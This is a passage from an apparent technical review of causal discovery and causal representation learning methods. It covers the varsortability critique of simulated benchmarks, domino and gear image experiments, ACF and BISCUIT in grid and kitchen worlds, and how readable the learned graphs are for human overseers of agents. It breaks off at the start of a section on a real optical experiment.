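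Joy and Zheleva also measured the damage from a wrong order by scrambling the true one. In random graphs with 100 variables and four arrows per variable, swapping neighbours in the order did no harm, but scrambling 20% of the order by swapping variables with their own causes cut the F1 score from 1 to 0.47. The same amount of scrambling cut it to 0.30 in graphs where a few variables have most of the links.

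The program never considers arrows that run against the assumed order, so it cannot find them. Leaving out a cause can also distort the strengths of other arrows, because the program attributes part of the missing cause's effect to related variables. An agent's log could lead to these errors if the sensor for a cause reports more slowly than the sensor for its effect, so that the effect is recorded first.

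### Clues that exist only in simulations

TriOpt's ordering step requires either that the noise never decreases from causes to effects or that the causal effects are strong enough. Simulated data often meet the first condition because of how researchers generate them.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) explains why this makes many benchmarks too easy. Suppose A causes B through the equation B = 1.5A + noise, where A and the noise each have variance 1. Then B has variance 1.5² + 1 = 3.25. The effect varies more than its cause because it includes the cause's variation plus its own noise. Variance keeps growing along a long chain, so a program can guess the causal order by sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance.

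They call the strength of this clue "varsortability", the share of directed paths in the graph that begin at a variable with a lower variance than the one where they end (ties count as half). A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations and more than 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

To show how much this matters, Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple program that sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. It matched the best continuous-optimisation programs on these benchmarks. When the researchers rescaled all the variables to have the same variance, NOTEARS and a similar program, GOLEM, could no longer recover the true graph or even its Markov equivalence class.

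The variances of real measurements give no such clue, because they depend on the choice of units. If A is a length in metres, recording it in centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000. A would then vary far more than B, and the sorting program would reverse the arrow.

This casts doubt on TriOpt's nearly perfect scores in simulations. Joy and Zheleva drew arrow strengths from the same range as the benchmarks that Reisach and colleagues criticise, and their algorithm doesn't rescale the variables. The simulations were also easy because, unlike in nature, every real arrow had a strength of at least 0.5. TriOpt deletes arrows weaker than 0.3, so the cut-off could remove noise with little risk to real arrows.

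TriOpt did much worse on more realistic data. Its F1 score was 0.54 on a simulated network of 107 plant genes, about 0.23 on smaller simulated gene networks, and between 0.25 and 0.28 on real measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human cells. NOTEARS scored 0.41 on the human cell data. The plant data came from linear equations and had 10,000 samples, so neither nonlinearity nor a shortage of data explains the drop on the plant data.

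CauScale and the benchmark by Suhr and colleagues both put all variables on the same scale, which removes the simplest version of the clue but perhaps not all of it. Reisach and colleagues show that the same simulations also leave a pattern in how the variables vary together, which a program can exploit even after rescaling. A network that trains on millions of simulated samples has ample data from which to learn this pattern.

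Knowing the time order makes the variance clue unnecessary, but time-stamped benchmarks can leak information about the graph in other ways. Reisach and colleagues mention a competition on climate time series in which the size of a regression coefficient indicated whether an arrow existed. Ordinary regression on the raw data beat the specialised causal discovery programs.

### A test on real genes

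Gene experiments are among the few sources of real data with both many variables and many interventions. Researchers disturb one gene at a time and measure how active the other genes are in thousands of single cells. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used such data to compare leading discovery methods and found that poor scalability limited performance. Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that used only observations, although they do better on simulated data.

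The second result is surprising, because interventions can settle directions that observations leave open, as with the propped-open door. This may be because real interventions are messier than simulated ones. Disturbing a gene may work only partly or affect other genes directly, whereas a simulator replaces exactly one equation. An agent's actions are messy in the same way, so the benefits of active exploration in simulated colour-changing worlds may not carry over to a physical robot. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues later turned the problem into a machine-learning contest in *The CausalBench challenge* (2023).

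CauScale's results on genes look better, but the gene data was simulated. After training on data from the same simulator, CauScale reached an average precision of 54% with 100 genes and 39% with 200, while no other method got above 6%. Peng and colleagues list tests on real observational data as future work.

### Reading a graph with hundreds of variables

These studies measured speed and accuracy but did not test whether people could use the graphs. Zhang and colleagues say that even a simulated humanoid robot has so many features that they overwhelm people, but they did not test this. The closest evidence is Kleinberg and Marsh's finding that diagrams with 12 variables did not improve lay readers' decisions, while smaller ones did. SPADE drew about 1,500 arrows for 1,600 variables. An overseer who spent five seconds on each arrow would need about two hours to view them all, and would still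 not see the 900 or so real arrows that SPADE missed.

Instead of the whole graph, a program could show only the causes of the variable in question, as the StarCraft II explanations did. But if every variable has two parents, going back just three steps can bring in 14 causes, more than Kleinberg and Marsh's large diagrams contained.

Longer explanations are also less likely to be complete. If a program finds 62% of the real arrows and misses the rest independently, a chain of three real arrows has a 24% chance of appearing in full. Otherwise, the explanation stops early or follows a different path, and the reader cannot tell that an arrow is missing.

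Merging variables would make the graph smaller. Two hundred sensor readings might become ten variables such as "the kitchen is safe to enter", although these could be as ambiguous as total cholesterol.

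## Learning cause and effect from images of dominoes and gears

The programs in the previous section start from a table with one column per variable, but a robot's camera supplies only pixels. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. People specify the variables, and a program learns to read their values from images and to work out which variables affect which.

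The main test scene contains a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp. Each has a continuous state, and they form a chain in which each item affects the next. Equations compute the seven states without simulating collisions between the dominoes, and a renderer draws the states as a 64 by 64 pixel image. The image includes a robot arm, but the arm stays still while the simulator changes the states directly.

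### What people supply

The program receives no arrows and no equations, but it does receive:

- the list of variables and what each one means
- 6,000 training images, each labelled with the numerical value of every variable
- for each intervention, the variable that the simulator set and the value it actually reached

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this is more help than several other methods of causal representation learning get. The 6,000 labels already form a table, so a program could look for links between the variables without any images. The program needs the images once it intervenes, because the simulator then returns only a picture and the value of the variable the program set. The program has to read the other six values from the picture.

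### One command, step by step

Suppose the command sets domino 2 to 0.75 standard deviations above its average in the training images. The example below uses invented numbers and leaves out one rescaling step.

1. **Reading the image.** An encoder, a neural network that compresses the image, turns it into seven numbers. Training pushes each number towards the label of one variable, so the third number always stands for domino 2. On an image where domino 2 really is at 0.75, the encoder reads 0.60.
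2. **Calibration.** The program learns a correction for each variable from 896 interventions, 128 per variable. For domino 2 it might be 1.2 × reading + 0.03, which turns 0.60 into 0.75. Readings and commands are now in the same units.
3. **Finding links.** Conditional independence tests on the corrected readings link each item to its neighbours in the chain. They leave all six links undirected, because the chain belongs to a Markov equivalence class of seven graphs, one for each item that could come first.
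4. **Finding directions.** The simulator sets domino 2 to many random values. The reading for domino 3 follows it (correlation 0.60) and the reading for domino 1 does not (0.03), so the program draws arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The tests found no colliders, so the later links must point onwards to the lamp. Only the link between the pusher and domino 1 needs another experiment.
5. **Predicting.** The program fits a linear equation for each variable, such as domino 3 = 0.8 × domino 2 + remainder. In the image at hand, domino 2 is at −0.5 and domino 3 at 0.1, so the remainder is 0.5. With domino 2 at 0.75, domino 3 moves to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Domino 4, the bell and the lamp follow in the same way, while the pusher and domino 1 keep their values.

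To draw the result, the program runs the calibration backwards, which turns 0.75 into 0.60 again, and passes the numbers to a decoder, the network that turns them back into an image. This requires a correction that never maps two readings to the same value. The full formula for variable j is

Tⱼ(z) = gⱼz + bⱼ + Σₗ wⱼₗ tanh(z − κₗ), with gⱼ > Σₗ |wⱼₗ|

The tanh terms add gentle bends at five fixed points κₗ, and the condition on gⱼ keeps the curve rising everywhere.

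If even one link in the graph remains undirected, the program refuses to make any predictions.

### Interventions against extra images

In three runs with separately trained encoders, Ding and colleagues compared interventions with equal numbers of extra ordinary images. The interventions recovered the true graph in every run. The extra images always left the directions of all six arrows undetermined, whether there were 1,800 or 3,600 of them, as theory predicts for graphs in the same Markov equivalence class. Both approaches relied on the calibration interventions to interpret the images, but neither used them as evidence about the arrows.

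The directions of the arrows matter a great deal for prediction. In a separate comparison, the researchers let a program without interventions pick any directions compatible with its tests. Its average prediction error was 0.70 for the dominoes and 0.72 for a set of gears, compared with 0.17 and 0.10 with interventions. In a pick-and-place scene, the two errors were equal because colliders determine four of the five arrows and the fixed rule for choosing directions evidently got the fifth right.

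Choosing the interventions cleverly saved nothing. The targeting rule sets whichever variable touches the most undirected links. It needed 1,800 interventions in one run and 3,600 in the other two, while simply taking turns needed 1,800 in every run. The table shows a second comparison with fresh samples, in which the totals include the 896 calibration records:

| Strategy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
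|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | 4,496 | failed after 11,696 | 4,496 |
| Random choice | 9,896 | 6,296 | 2,696 |
| Taking turns | 2,696 | 2,696 | 2,696 |

Taking turns was lucky because it begins with the pusher, the first item in the chain. Seeing domino 1 respond to the pusher is enough to determine the direction of all six arrows. The targeting rule selects domino 1 instead, because five items tie with two undirected links each and domino 1 has the lowest number. This choice requires establishing that the pusher does not respond to domino 1.

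In the failed run, the correlation between the two readings was 0.153, just above the program's limit of 0.15 for "no response", so the program left the link undirected and kept setting the pusher until its budget ran out. Domino 1 has no effect on the pusher, and with 1,800 images chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.05. The encoder's reading of the pusher therefore probably also depends slightly on domino 1.

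In eight new runs, a stricter rule for drawing arrows recovered the whole graph with all three strategies, whereas the fixed limit did so in only four of the eight with targeting. However, the researchers chose the stricter rule by checking candidate rules against the true graphs from earlier runs, which is impossible when the true graph is unknown. The threshold for Wang and colleagues' robot arm has the same limitation.

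### Better readings, similar predictions

Calibration reduced the mean squared error of the readings by 42% in the three domino runs. It reduced the error in the predicted changes to other variables by only 9% for moderate commands and 5% for large ones, and in each case the error rose in one of the three runs. A straight-line correction did slightly better than the curved one on moderate commands and slightly worse on large ones. With the gears, both corrections made the predictions worse.

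One limit is that the renderer draws each state through an S-shaped curve that flattens at the extremes. Extreme states on the same side therefore look almost identical in the image, and no correction can restore the difference between them. For example, a state of 1.5 appears at 99.7% of full strength and a state of 2 at 99.95%.

Accurate readings also don't guarantee accurate predictions. Retraining the last layer of the encoder and the decoder in the ordinary way made the readings more accurate than calibration did, but the error in predicted changes was two to three times as large.

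### Two older programs

Ding and colleagues compared their complete system with two earlier programs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, also use a label for each variable, but their program learns the graph while it learns to read the images, and it performs no interventions in the environment. Between encoder and decoder sits a layer that computes each variable from its parents:

z = Aᵀz + ε

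Here z is the list of variables, ε is independent noise and A is a table of arrow strengths. Training pushes A towards a graph without loops. In the paper's example of a pendulum and a lamp, changing the pendulum's angle in this layer should move its shadow, but changing the shadow should not move the pendulum.

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the domino study's researchers, attaches CausalVAE to programs that predict the next state of a scene. In one test with three bodies attracting one another, the program ranked the correct outcome first for 41% of "what if" questions, up from 11% without CausalVAE. This version can also train without labels, but the paper's proof that the data determine the graph assumes that known simulator states fix the meaning of every learned variable.

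The second rival method, the implicit latent causal model, needs no labels, not even for which variable changed. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) train it on pairs of images from before and after an intervention. They prove that such pairs determine the variables and the causal graph, up to the order and scale of the variables. The proof assumes that every variable is sometimes intervened on, that an intervention cuts the variable off from its usual causes, and that the background noise of all the other variables stays the same. Their first version learned an explicit graph, and training could get stuck on a wrong one because finding the variables and finding the graph depend on each other. The implicit version learns how noise produces each variable and extracts the graph afterwards.

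### Graph errors in eight tasks

The table gives the structural Hamming distance for each task. "Arrows" is the number of arrows in the true graph, where the paper describes that graph. The last column shows how well the new program ranks real arrows above false ones, with 1 as a perfect score. *CausalWorld* (2020) simulates a robot doing manipulation tasks in surroundings that researchers can change.

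| Task | Arrows | New program | CausalVAE | Implicit model | Ranking score, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino chain | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.85 |
| Colliding dominoes | – | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Pick and place | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Balance | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.41 |
| Gears | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0.79 |
| Spring | – | 9 | 11 | 17 | 0.24 |
| Seesaw | – | 5 | 7 | 8 | 0.59 |
| CausalWorld | – | 4 | 11 | 16 | 0.28 |

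The new program made the fewest errors in six of the eight tasks, but a graph with no arrows, which would have one error for each real arrow it lacks, would have fewer errors on Balance and Gears. The implicit model made as many errors as there are real arrows in all four tasks where that number is known, which suggests that it found few or none of them. These comparisons assume that the runs in the table used the graphs described elsewhere in the paper, but it is unclear whether they did.

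The paper's other results are hard to reconcile with the table. In separate runs, the program recovered the gears graph perfectly eight times out of eight and the balance graph seven times out of eight. Ding and colleagues report the two sets of runs separately but don't explain why the results differ.

The Spring result is weak and impossible to interpret. The scene comes from *CAUSAL3D* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test images. The scene's graph has only two arrows, which show that a block's weight and the spring's stiffness both affect how far the spring deforms. Three variables form three pairs, so a graph over them could contain at most three errors if each pair counts once. Nine errors, or 17 for the implicit model, must refer to something else. The same problem affects Seesaw, which also has three variables. The paper does not report which variables it scored in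 these two tasks or in CausalWorld.

### Comparisons that are not equal

When predicting the effects of interventions, the new program made errors 14 to 103 times smaller than the better rival's, depending on the task. Gaps this large suggest that the rivals barely worked. In one pick-and-place run, the implicit model's reconstructions were less accurate than showing the average training image every time. With the colliding dominoes, a command to topple the first domino changed its image only about 1/435 as much as it should have. Ding and colleagues say that this version was not adequately trained and that its results do not show what the method can do in general.

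The paper lists several other ways in which the comparisons were unequal. The implicit model was given a different amount of data and was run only once on the colliding dominoes. In one comparison on those dominoes, CausalVAE received more labels than the new program. The prediction scores also exclude every question that a program could not answer, so the programs may have been scored on different questions.

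The researchers claim specific benefits only where they ran controlled comparisons, such as comparing interventions with extra images. Nobody outside the team can currently rerun even those comparisons, because the training code, data and trained models are private.

### Reading a graph whose names came first

If variables are named in advance, nobody has to work out later what each one represents. In the domino program, for example, the third number represents "domino 2" from the start. Brehmer and colleagues illustrate what happens without such names, using a row of stones that can stand or fall. One model's first variable records whether the first stone from the front is standing, and another's records whether the first stone from the back has fallen. Both models fit the images equally well, so a person has to work out which one the program learned.

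The name can still misdescribe the reading behind it. If the reading called "pusher" contains a little information about domino 1, as the failed run suggests, the graph does not show it. The graph does show one kind of uncertainty, since an undirected link means that the program has not determined which variable affects the other.

Fixing the list of variables in advance also gives the program no way to find ones that people left out. The four variables for the colliding dominoes each record whether one domino ends up fallen, but they omit the small starting differences that can make a later domino fall on its own. When told to keep the first domino upright, one version of the program wrongly changed the outcome for a later domino that had fallen independently.

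Someone who checks the program by looking at pictures of the predicted outcome may see errors that the decoder introduced. After large commands in the domino chain, the first decoder drew visible changes in items that the program's state description held exactly fixed. The average error in those items was 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining only the decoder reduced it to 0.018 without changing any predicted state. Ding and colleagues measured these errors with another neural network and did not test whether people could use the graphs or the pictures.

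## Finding state variables from an agent's own actions in grid worlds

The domino program learned to read its seven variables from 6,000 labelled images. An agent exploring a new place has no labels, but it has a record of which action it took before each new image. Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), a program by Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, uses this record to look for state variables in images of small grid worlds, including DoorKey.

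### Why images alone are not enough

A program that has only unrelated images can try to find the variables behind them by looking for numbers that are statistically independent of one another, an approach called independent component analysis. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that this approach has far too many solutions if the true variables can combine into an image in any smooth, reversible way.

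*Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) gives the construction behind the proof. For images with two pixels, it produces two numbers. The first is the first pixel's brightness percentile among all the images. The second is the second pixel's brightness percentile among only those images in which the first pixel is equally bright. Whatever the first number is, the second is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the two are independent. A program looking for independent variables would accept them, although the first describes just one pixel. Since any pixel could come first, any pixel could count as one of the true variables, a result that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

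*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that when the true variables are independent, a program cannot identify them from images alone. For any description that matches the true variables exactly, there are infinitely many others that produce the same images equally often, but in which changing any one true variable changes every learned variable.

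The theorem covers arbitrary worlds, so it does not rule out success in a world with special structure, but the program has to assume that structure. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good networks without the true labels.

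Hyvärinen and colleagues list three kinds of extra information that can remove the ambiguity: dependence between successive moments, statistics that change over time, and an observed "auxiliary variable" that alters how the hidden variables behave. An agent's action can serve as the auxiliary variable.

### A position and its rotation

An example shows how actions help. An agent's position on an open floor can be written as (x, y) or, using axes rotated by 45 degrees, as (u, v), where u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2. The agent slips a little as it moves, with normally distributed errors of equal variance along x and y.

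Say the agent is at (3, 2), moves right, and lands at (4.1, 1.9) instead of (4, 2). In the first description the errors are 0.1 and −0.1, and their squares add up to 0.02. In the rotated description the errors are 0 and −0.14, and their squares also add up to 0.02. With errors of this kind, the probability of a landing point depends only on this sum, so the two descriptions always predict equally well. They differ in how many numbers each action changes:

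| Action | Change in (x, y) | Change in (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Move up | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

A program that selects variables so that each action changes as few of them as possible will select x and y. This result depends on the agent's controls as well as on the floor. If the agent could only move diagonally, like a bishop in chess, the same program would select u and v, which a person would probably find harder to read.

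### Comparing an action with doing nothing

ACF requires a "no-op", an action a₀ that has no effect on the world, so that the agent can observe what changes without its intervention. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues illustrate this with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. The lamp occasionally turns on or changes colour without anyone touching it.

As an invented example, suppose the lamp is off. If nobody touches it, it has a 5% chance of coming on and a 10% chance of changing its colour setting. Pressing the power switch raises the chance of it coming on to 95% and doesn't affect the colour setting. The lamp then comes on with its colour unchanged in 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of cases, compared with 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% if nobody presses anything. It comes on with a changed colour in 9.5% of cases, compared with 0.5%. The ratio is 19 in both cases because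 the colour probabilities cancel out, so it depends only on the power.

ACF estimates this ratio from images. If x is the image before the action, x′ the image after it, and sⱼ the one true variable that action a affects, then

log [ T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀) ] = log [ T(sⱼ′ | s, a) / T(sⱼ′ | s, a₀) ]

The left side contains only images and actions, which the agent has, and the right side contains only the next value of the variable the agent wants to find. Turning states into images multiplies the probabilities by an unknown factor, but this factor is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels too.

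An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, z. For each number, a separate small network computes an "energy" E(zᵢ′, a, z), a score for how well the next value zᵢ′ fits the action and the present state. Training combines four losses:

- The inverse loss rewards the program for working out which action was taken from the states before and after it.
- The forward loss rewards it for picking the real next state out of a batch of other states.
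- The ratio loss rewards it for recognising, for each action, which transitions that action produced. The program has to do this using only the sum of E(zᵢ′, a, z) − E(zᵢ′, a₀, z) over all i.
- The policy loss trains an estimate of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so that common actions do not distort the ratio.

The inverse and forward losses keep the information needed to predict what actions do, but they don't distinguish the original position from a rotated one. The ratio loss is supposed to determine which of the two the program learns.

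### Four conditions

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the learned variables match the true ones, apart from their order and a reversible change of scale in each, if the encoder is smooth and reversible and four conditions hold:

1. The true states form a single connected, continuous region, and the process that turns states into images is also smooth and reversible. Connectedness prevents a learned number from tracking x in one part of the world and y in another.
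2. Every variable has an action that affects it, and the effect differs enough from what would have happened anyway. Formally, the ratio has to change with the variable's next value.
3. The energies match the true log-probabilities of each variable's next value, so training has to have succeeded.
4. For each action, the difference in energy between the action and the no-op depends on at most one learned variable.

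The fourth condition is unusual because it concerns the description the program learns. No loss enforces it directly, but Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the ratio loss encourages it, because the classifiers compete to capture what distinguishes each action. A user could still check it without knowing the true state, by counting how many learned variables respond to each action.

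Grid worlds break the first condition because the agent moves between discrete tiles. Without that condition, the key and the door can be merged into the single "progress" variable described earlier. This variable holds the same information as two separate variables, because the door cannot open until the agent has the key. Picking up the key and opening the door each change only this variable, so the fourth condition would not rule it out. Two continuous variables could not be merged this way, because no smooth, reversible encoder can combine them into one.

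The proof also fits DoorKey poorly, because one step uses a state in which every variable has its own action that changes it. DoorKey has no such state, since the agent can pick up the key only when it doesn't have it, and can open the locked door only when it does. Combining evidence from different states might repair the proof, but the current theorem is of little help in predicting whether ACF should succeed in DoorKey.

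### Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey

The program learned from 150,000 transitions in each world, shown as colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. To score it, the researchers trained small networks to predict each true variable from each learned one and calculated R², the share of a variable's variation that the prediction accounts for. In a perfect result, each true variable has one learned variable that predicts it with an R² of 1, and all the others have an R² of 0. The "diagonal" score is the average R² of the matched pairs. The "off-diagonal" score takes the highest R² for each variable outside its matched pair and averages these values.

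In Taxi, a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid picks up a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. ACF beat the three programs it was compared with, and adjusting some of its learned variables moved the passenger in the image.

In FourRooms, the agent can turn, and there is no passenger or key. Moving forward changes x if the agent faces east and y if it faces north, so the variable affected by this action depends on the agent's direction. ACF can represent this because its energies depend on the current state. The other methods all had difficulty, especially Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity (DMS), which assumes the same sparse graph in every situation.

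DoorKey was the hardest of the three. The abstract of the paper states that ACF "recovers the ground-truth controllable factors" in all three worlds, but in DoorKey its average diagonal score was only 0.565. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also removed the losses one at a time there. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five training runs:

| Version | Diagonal (ideally 1) | Off-diagonal (ideally 0) |
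|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.565 ± 0.042 | 0.250 ± 0.021 |
| Without inverse loss | 0.529 ± 0.027 | 0.192 ± 0.028 |
| Without ratio loss | 0.508 ± 0.077 | 0.235 ± 0.035 |
| Without policy loss | 0.463 ± 0.069 | 0.230 ± 0.054 |
| Without forward loss | 0.199 ± 0.059 | 0.103 ± 0.034 |

The ratio is the central idea of the method, but removing it lowered the diagonal score by only 0.057, less than the spread between runs of that version, and slightly improved the off-diagonal score. The forward loss, which does not separate the variables, mattered far more. Five runs are too few to conclude that the ratio doesn't help, but they provide little evidence that it does.

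### The missing door

Part of the shortfall in DoorKey comes from a variable that ACF was not designed to find. The game places the door at random at the start of each episode and never moves it, so no action affects its position. No single learned variable captured the door's y coordinate. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues argue that the program doesn't need to separate out the door's position, although the agent has to perceive it to open the door. DMS partly found the position because it also uses the pattern of which variables influence which.

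This explains only some of the gap. ACF learned seven numbers in DoorKey. If there were also seven true variables and the door's y coordinate scored zero, the other six would still average only 0.66.

Missing the door's position could be a serious omission for an overseer. If an agent walks into the wall next to the door, the overseer would first check where the agent's representation places the door. The same applies to anything else that is action-relevant in Wang and colleagues' sense, such as a fixed obstacle, because nothing in ACF leads it to give these things separate variables.

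Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also point out that a perfect score may be impossible, because the true variables can depend on each other. In Taxi, for example, the passenger moves only when riding in the taxi. Suppose the passenger rides in 40% of the records, and the two positions are otherwise unrelated and equally spread out. The taxi's true x coordinate then predicts the passenger's with an R² of 0.4² = 0.16, so even a flawless set of learned variables would have an off-diagonal score above zero. This dependence cannot explain a low diagonal score, however, because a correctly learned variable predicts its true counterpart perfectly regardless of how the true variables are related.

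### BISCUIT: touched or not touched

*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023), an earlier program for simulated robots, assumes instead that each variable follows one of two rules at each step, depending on whether the agent's action interacts with it. The program receives the action as input, for example as the position of a robot arm, but not information about which variables the action affects. CITRIS, an earlier method from the same group, needed that information.

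The rotated position again shows why this helps. Suppose touching a variable raises its average next value from 0 to 1. With two variables, an action can touch neither, only the first, only the second, or both. Each true variable has two possible averages, 0 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, u has the averages 0, 0.71 and 1.41, and v has −0.71, 0 and 0.71. A yes-or-no switch can produce only two averages, so the program has to reject the rotated description.

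Unlike ACF's theorem, this approach allows a single action to affect several variables at once. It requires every variable to have a "distinct interaction pattern", so that no two variables are always affected together. This takes few actions because each variable's pattern works like a binary code. If the patterns do not depend on the previous state, K variables need as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 different actions. For 18 variables that is six actions, while an older method needs at least 2K + 1, or 37.

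The theorem also requires the effects of touching to be varied enough. This holds if touching changes a variable's distribution in more than a simple way, for example by changing its spread as well as its average, or if the effect depends on the previous state differently for each variable. Collisions often meet the second condition because the result depends on how each object was already moving.

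Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT in a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, such as whether the microwave is on and whether an egg is cooked. The agent acts by selecting a point in the image. BISCUIT reached a diagonal score of 0.96 and an off-diagonal score of 0.15, compared with 0.63 and 0.45 for the best of three older methods. Most of BISCUIT's confusion was between the egg and a plate, the only movable objects. They cannot occupy the same place, and the agent can hold only one at a time.

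On a simulated three-fingered robot, the diagonal score was 0.97, compared with at most 0.32 for the older methods. The older methods failed to draw the robot's fingers and the cube it was handling, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The cube's position, rotation and velocity counted as one variable because the robot always affects them together.

BISCUIT might not do better than ACF in DoorKey, despite its much higher scores. Its theorem requires each variable to have a distinct interaction pattern in every previous state. The door's position has no such pattern because no action touches it, so the theorem does not cover it either. In most DoorKey states, no action affects the key or the door, whereas an agent that can click on any visible object has much more control.

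BISCUIT can also combine variables from different images. Lippe and colleagues took an image with a raw egg and the stove off, and replaced the stove's learned variable with its value from an image where the stove was on. The result showed a raw egg on a burning stove, a scene the simulator never produces because the egg cooks as soon as the stove comes on. The edit therefore shows that BISCUIT stores the egg and the stove separately, but it leaves out the stove's effect on the egg. BISCUIT needs a causal graph to include that effect. Lippe and colleagues note that once the variables are known, independence tests can find the graph's arrows, since in their setting all arrows run from one time step to the next.

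### CauseOccam: the fewest arrows

Volodin (2021) had already tried to learn the variables and the graph together in the master's thesis *CauseOccam*. The idea was based on the observation that people give short explanations with few causes, such as saying they chose a restaurant because it has vegan sandwiches. The program turns pixels into a set of features and predicts each feature's next value from the present ones. It switches individual arrows on or off to look for the graph with the fewest arrows that still predicts to a chosen standard.

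This favors a simple graph, whereas ACF counts the effects of each action. Volodin reports that in test environments, the program could find the graph with the fewest arrows among its learned features.

The graph with the fewest arrows may not be the most useful one to read. The door world has 11 arrows when the key and the door are separate variables. Merging them into "progress" leaves three variables and seven arrows: three into progress, three into position and one into direction. The merged graph predicts just as well, so a program that minimises arrows would choose it, even though it hides that opening the door requires the key.

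### What identifiability leaves open

Even a perfect result under these theorems is not yet a readable state description. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, give a commonly used definition of identifiability. Each learned variable Zⱼ has to be a reversible function of exactly one true variable Z*:

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j))

Here π is an unknown reordering and ψⱼ is an unknown change of scale. A weaker version requires only that each group of learned variables matches a group of true ones, which Li and colleagues say is often more realistic. In the robot experiment, for example, the cube's position, rotation and velocity form one group and may still be mixed together within it.

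The order is the easier problem. The door might be variable 2 in one training run and variable 5 in the next. The scale is harder because ψⱼ can bend and stretch the values as well as flip them. An agent's x coordinates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 might appear as 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.8. An overseer who sees a change from 0.2 to 0.1 could easily think the agent has hardly moved, although it has moved one cell, the same distance as from 0.9 to 0.2.

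The published scores avoid both problems by using the true state. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues fit a network from every learned variable to every true one, which undoes any change of scale. They then search for the one-to-one matching with the highest diagonal score, out of 5,040 possibilities if there are seven variables. Lippe and colleagues also choose the best matching. This is a fair test of whether the learned variables contain the information about the true ones and keep it separated, but it requires knowing the true variables.

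The same difficulty may affect training. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method but do not state how they chose the best one. If they compared scores against the true state, a user who doesn't know the true state could not choose the same way. Locatello and colleagues found this problem with their 12,000 networks. People also chose the number of learned variables separately for each world.

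Learned variables can be interpreted without full ground-truth labels. Lippe and colleagues suggest that a few examples labelled with the variables an action affected would be enough to work out the order of the learned variables. In a simulator, a person could open a door and see which learned variable changes. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues group images by the value of one learned variable, so that a reader can look for what the images have in common.

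After these checks, a person, or perhaps a language model, must still name the variables. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* points out that methods for separating variables do not take people's vocabulary into account, so separating the variables well does not readily justify giving them human names. A learned variable may not match any ordinary word, and an idea such as "the way is clear" may depend on several variables.

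### The case for discrete variables

Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) argue in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that the problem of scale is a reason to prefer variables with only a few possible values. Even in favourable conditions, continuous variables can be identified only up to reordering and rescaling the variables, so a particular number has no stable meaning. Discrete variables can be identifiable up to reordering alone.

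A cut-off chosen for a continuous variable in one training run may not work in the next. Suppose "door open" is 0.8 and "door shut" is 0.1 in one run, and an overseer sets an alarm for values above 0.5. In the next run, the same states might be 0.3 and −0.6, so the alarm would never sound. A variable with only two values needs no cut-off, and the overseer can learn which value means open by checking it against one open door.

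The method models the data with hidden binary variables, a causal graph among them, and a second graph linking each hidden variable to the measurements it affects. It fits this model to the data, samples the hidden variables from the fitted model, and searches for the causal graph that best explains those samples. The proof requires no interventions. This is consistent with the older impossibility results because the method assumes much more about how the hidden variables produce the data. In particular, each measurement depends directly on only some of the hidden variables, and the measurements are independent given the hidden variables. Without interventions, the search still recovers the causal graph only up to its Markov equivalence class.

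Zhang, Wang and Gu applied the method to artificial images and to educational test results, where the hidden variables represent whether a student has mastered each skill. They did not test it on an agent. The method would suit much of DoorKey, since the key, the door and the agent's direction have only a few values each, and the theory extends to ordered variables with more than two values. ACF stores even the state of the door on a continuous scale from −1 to 1.

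## A test on a real optical experiment

The programs that learned variables from dominoes, grid worlds and simulated kitchens all worked on computer-generated images. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tried three methods of this kind on photographs from a real optical experiment. They controlled the experiment's settings, so they knew what the methods should find, but none of the methods recovered those settings.

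Failing this test is more informative than passing it. Gamella and colleagues expect a method that fails on such a simple system to also fail on more complex ones, but a method that passes might still fail elsewhere.

### Five settings and a camera

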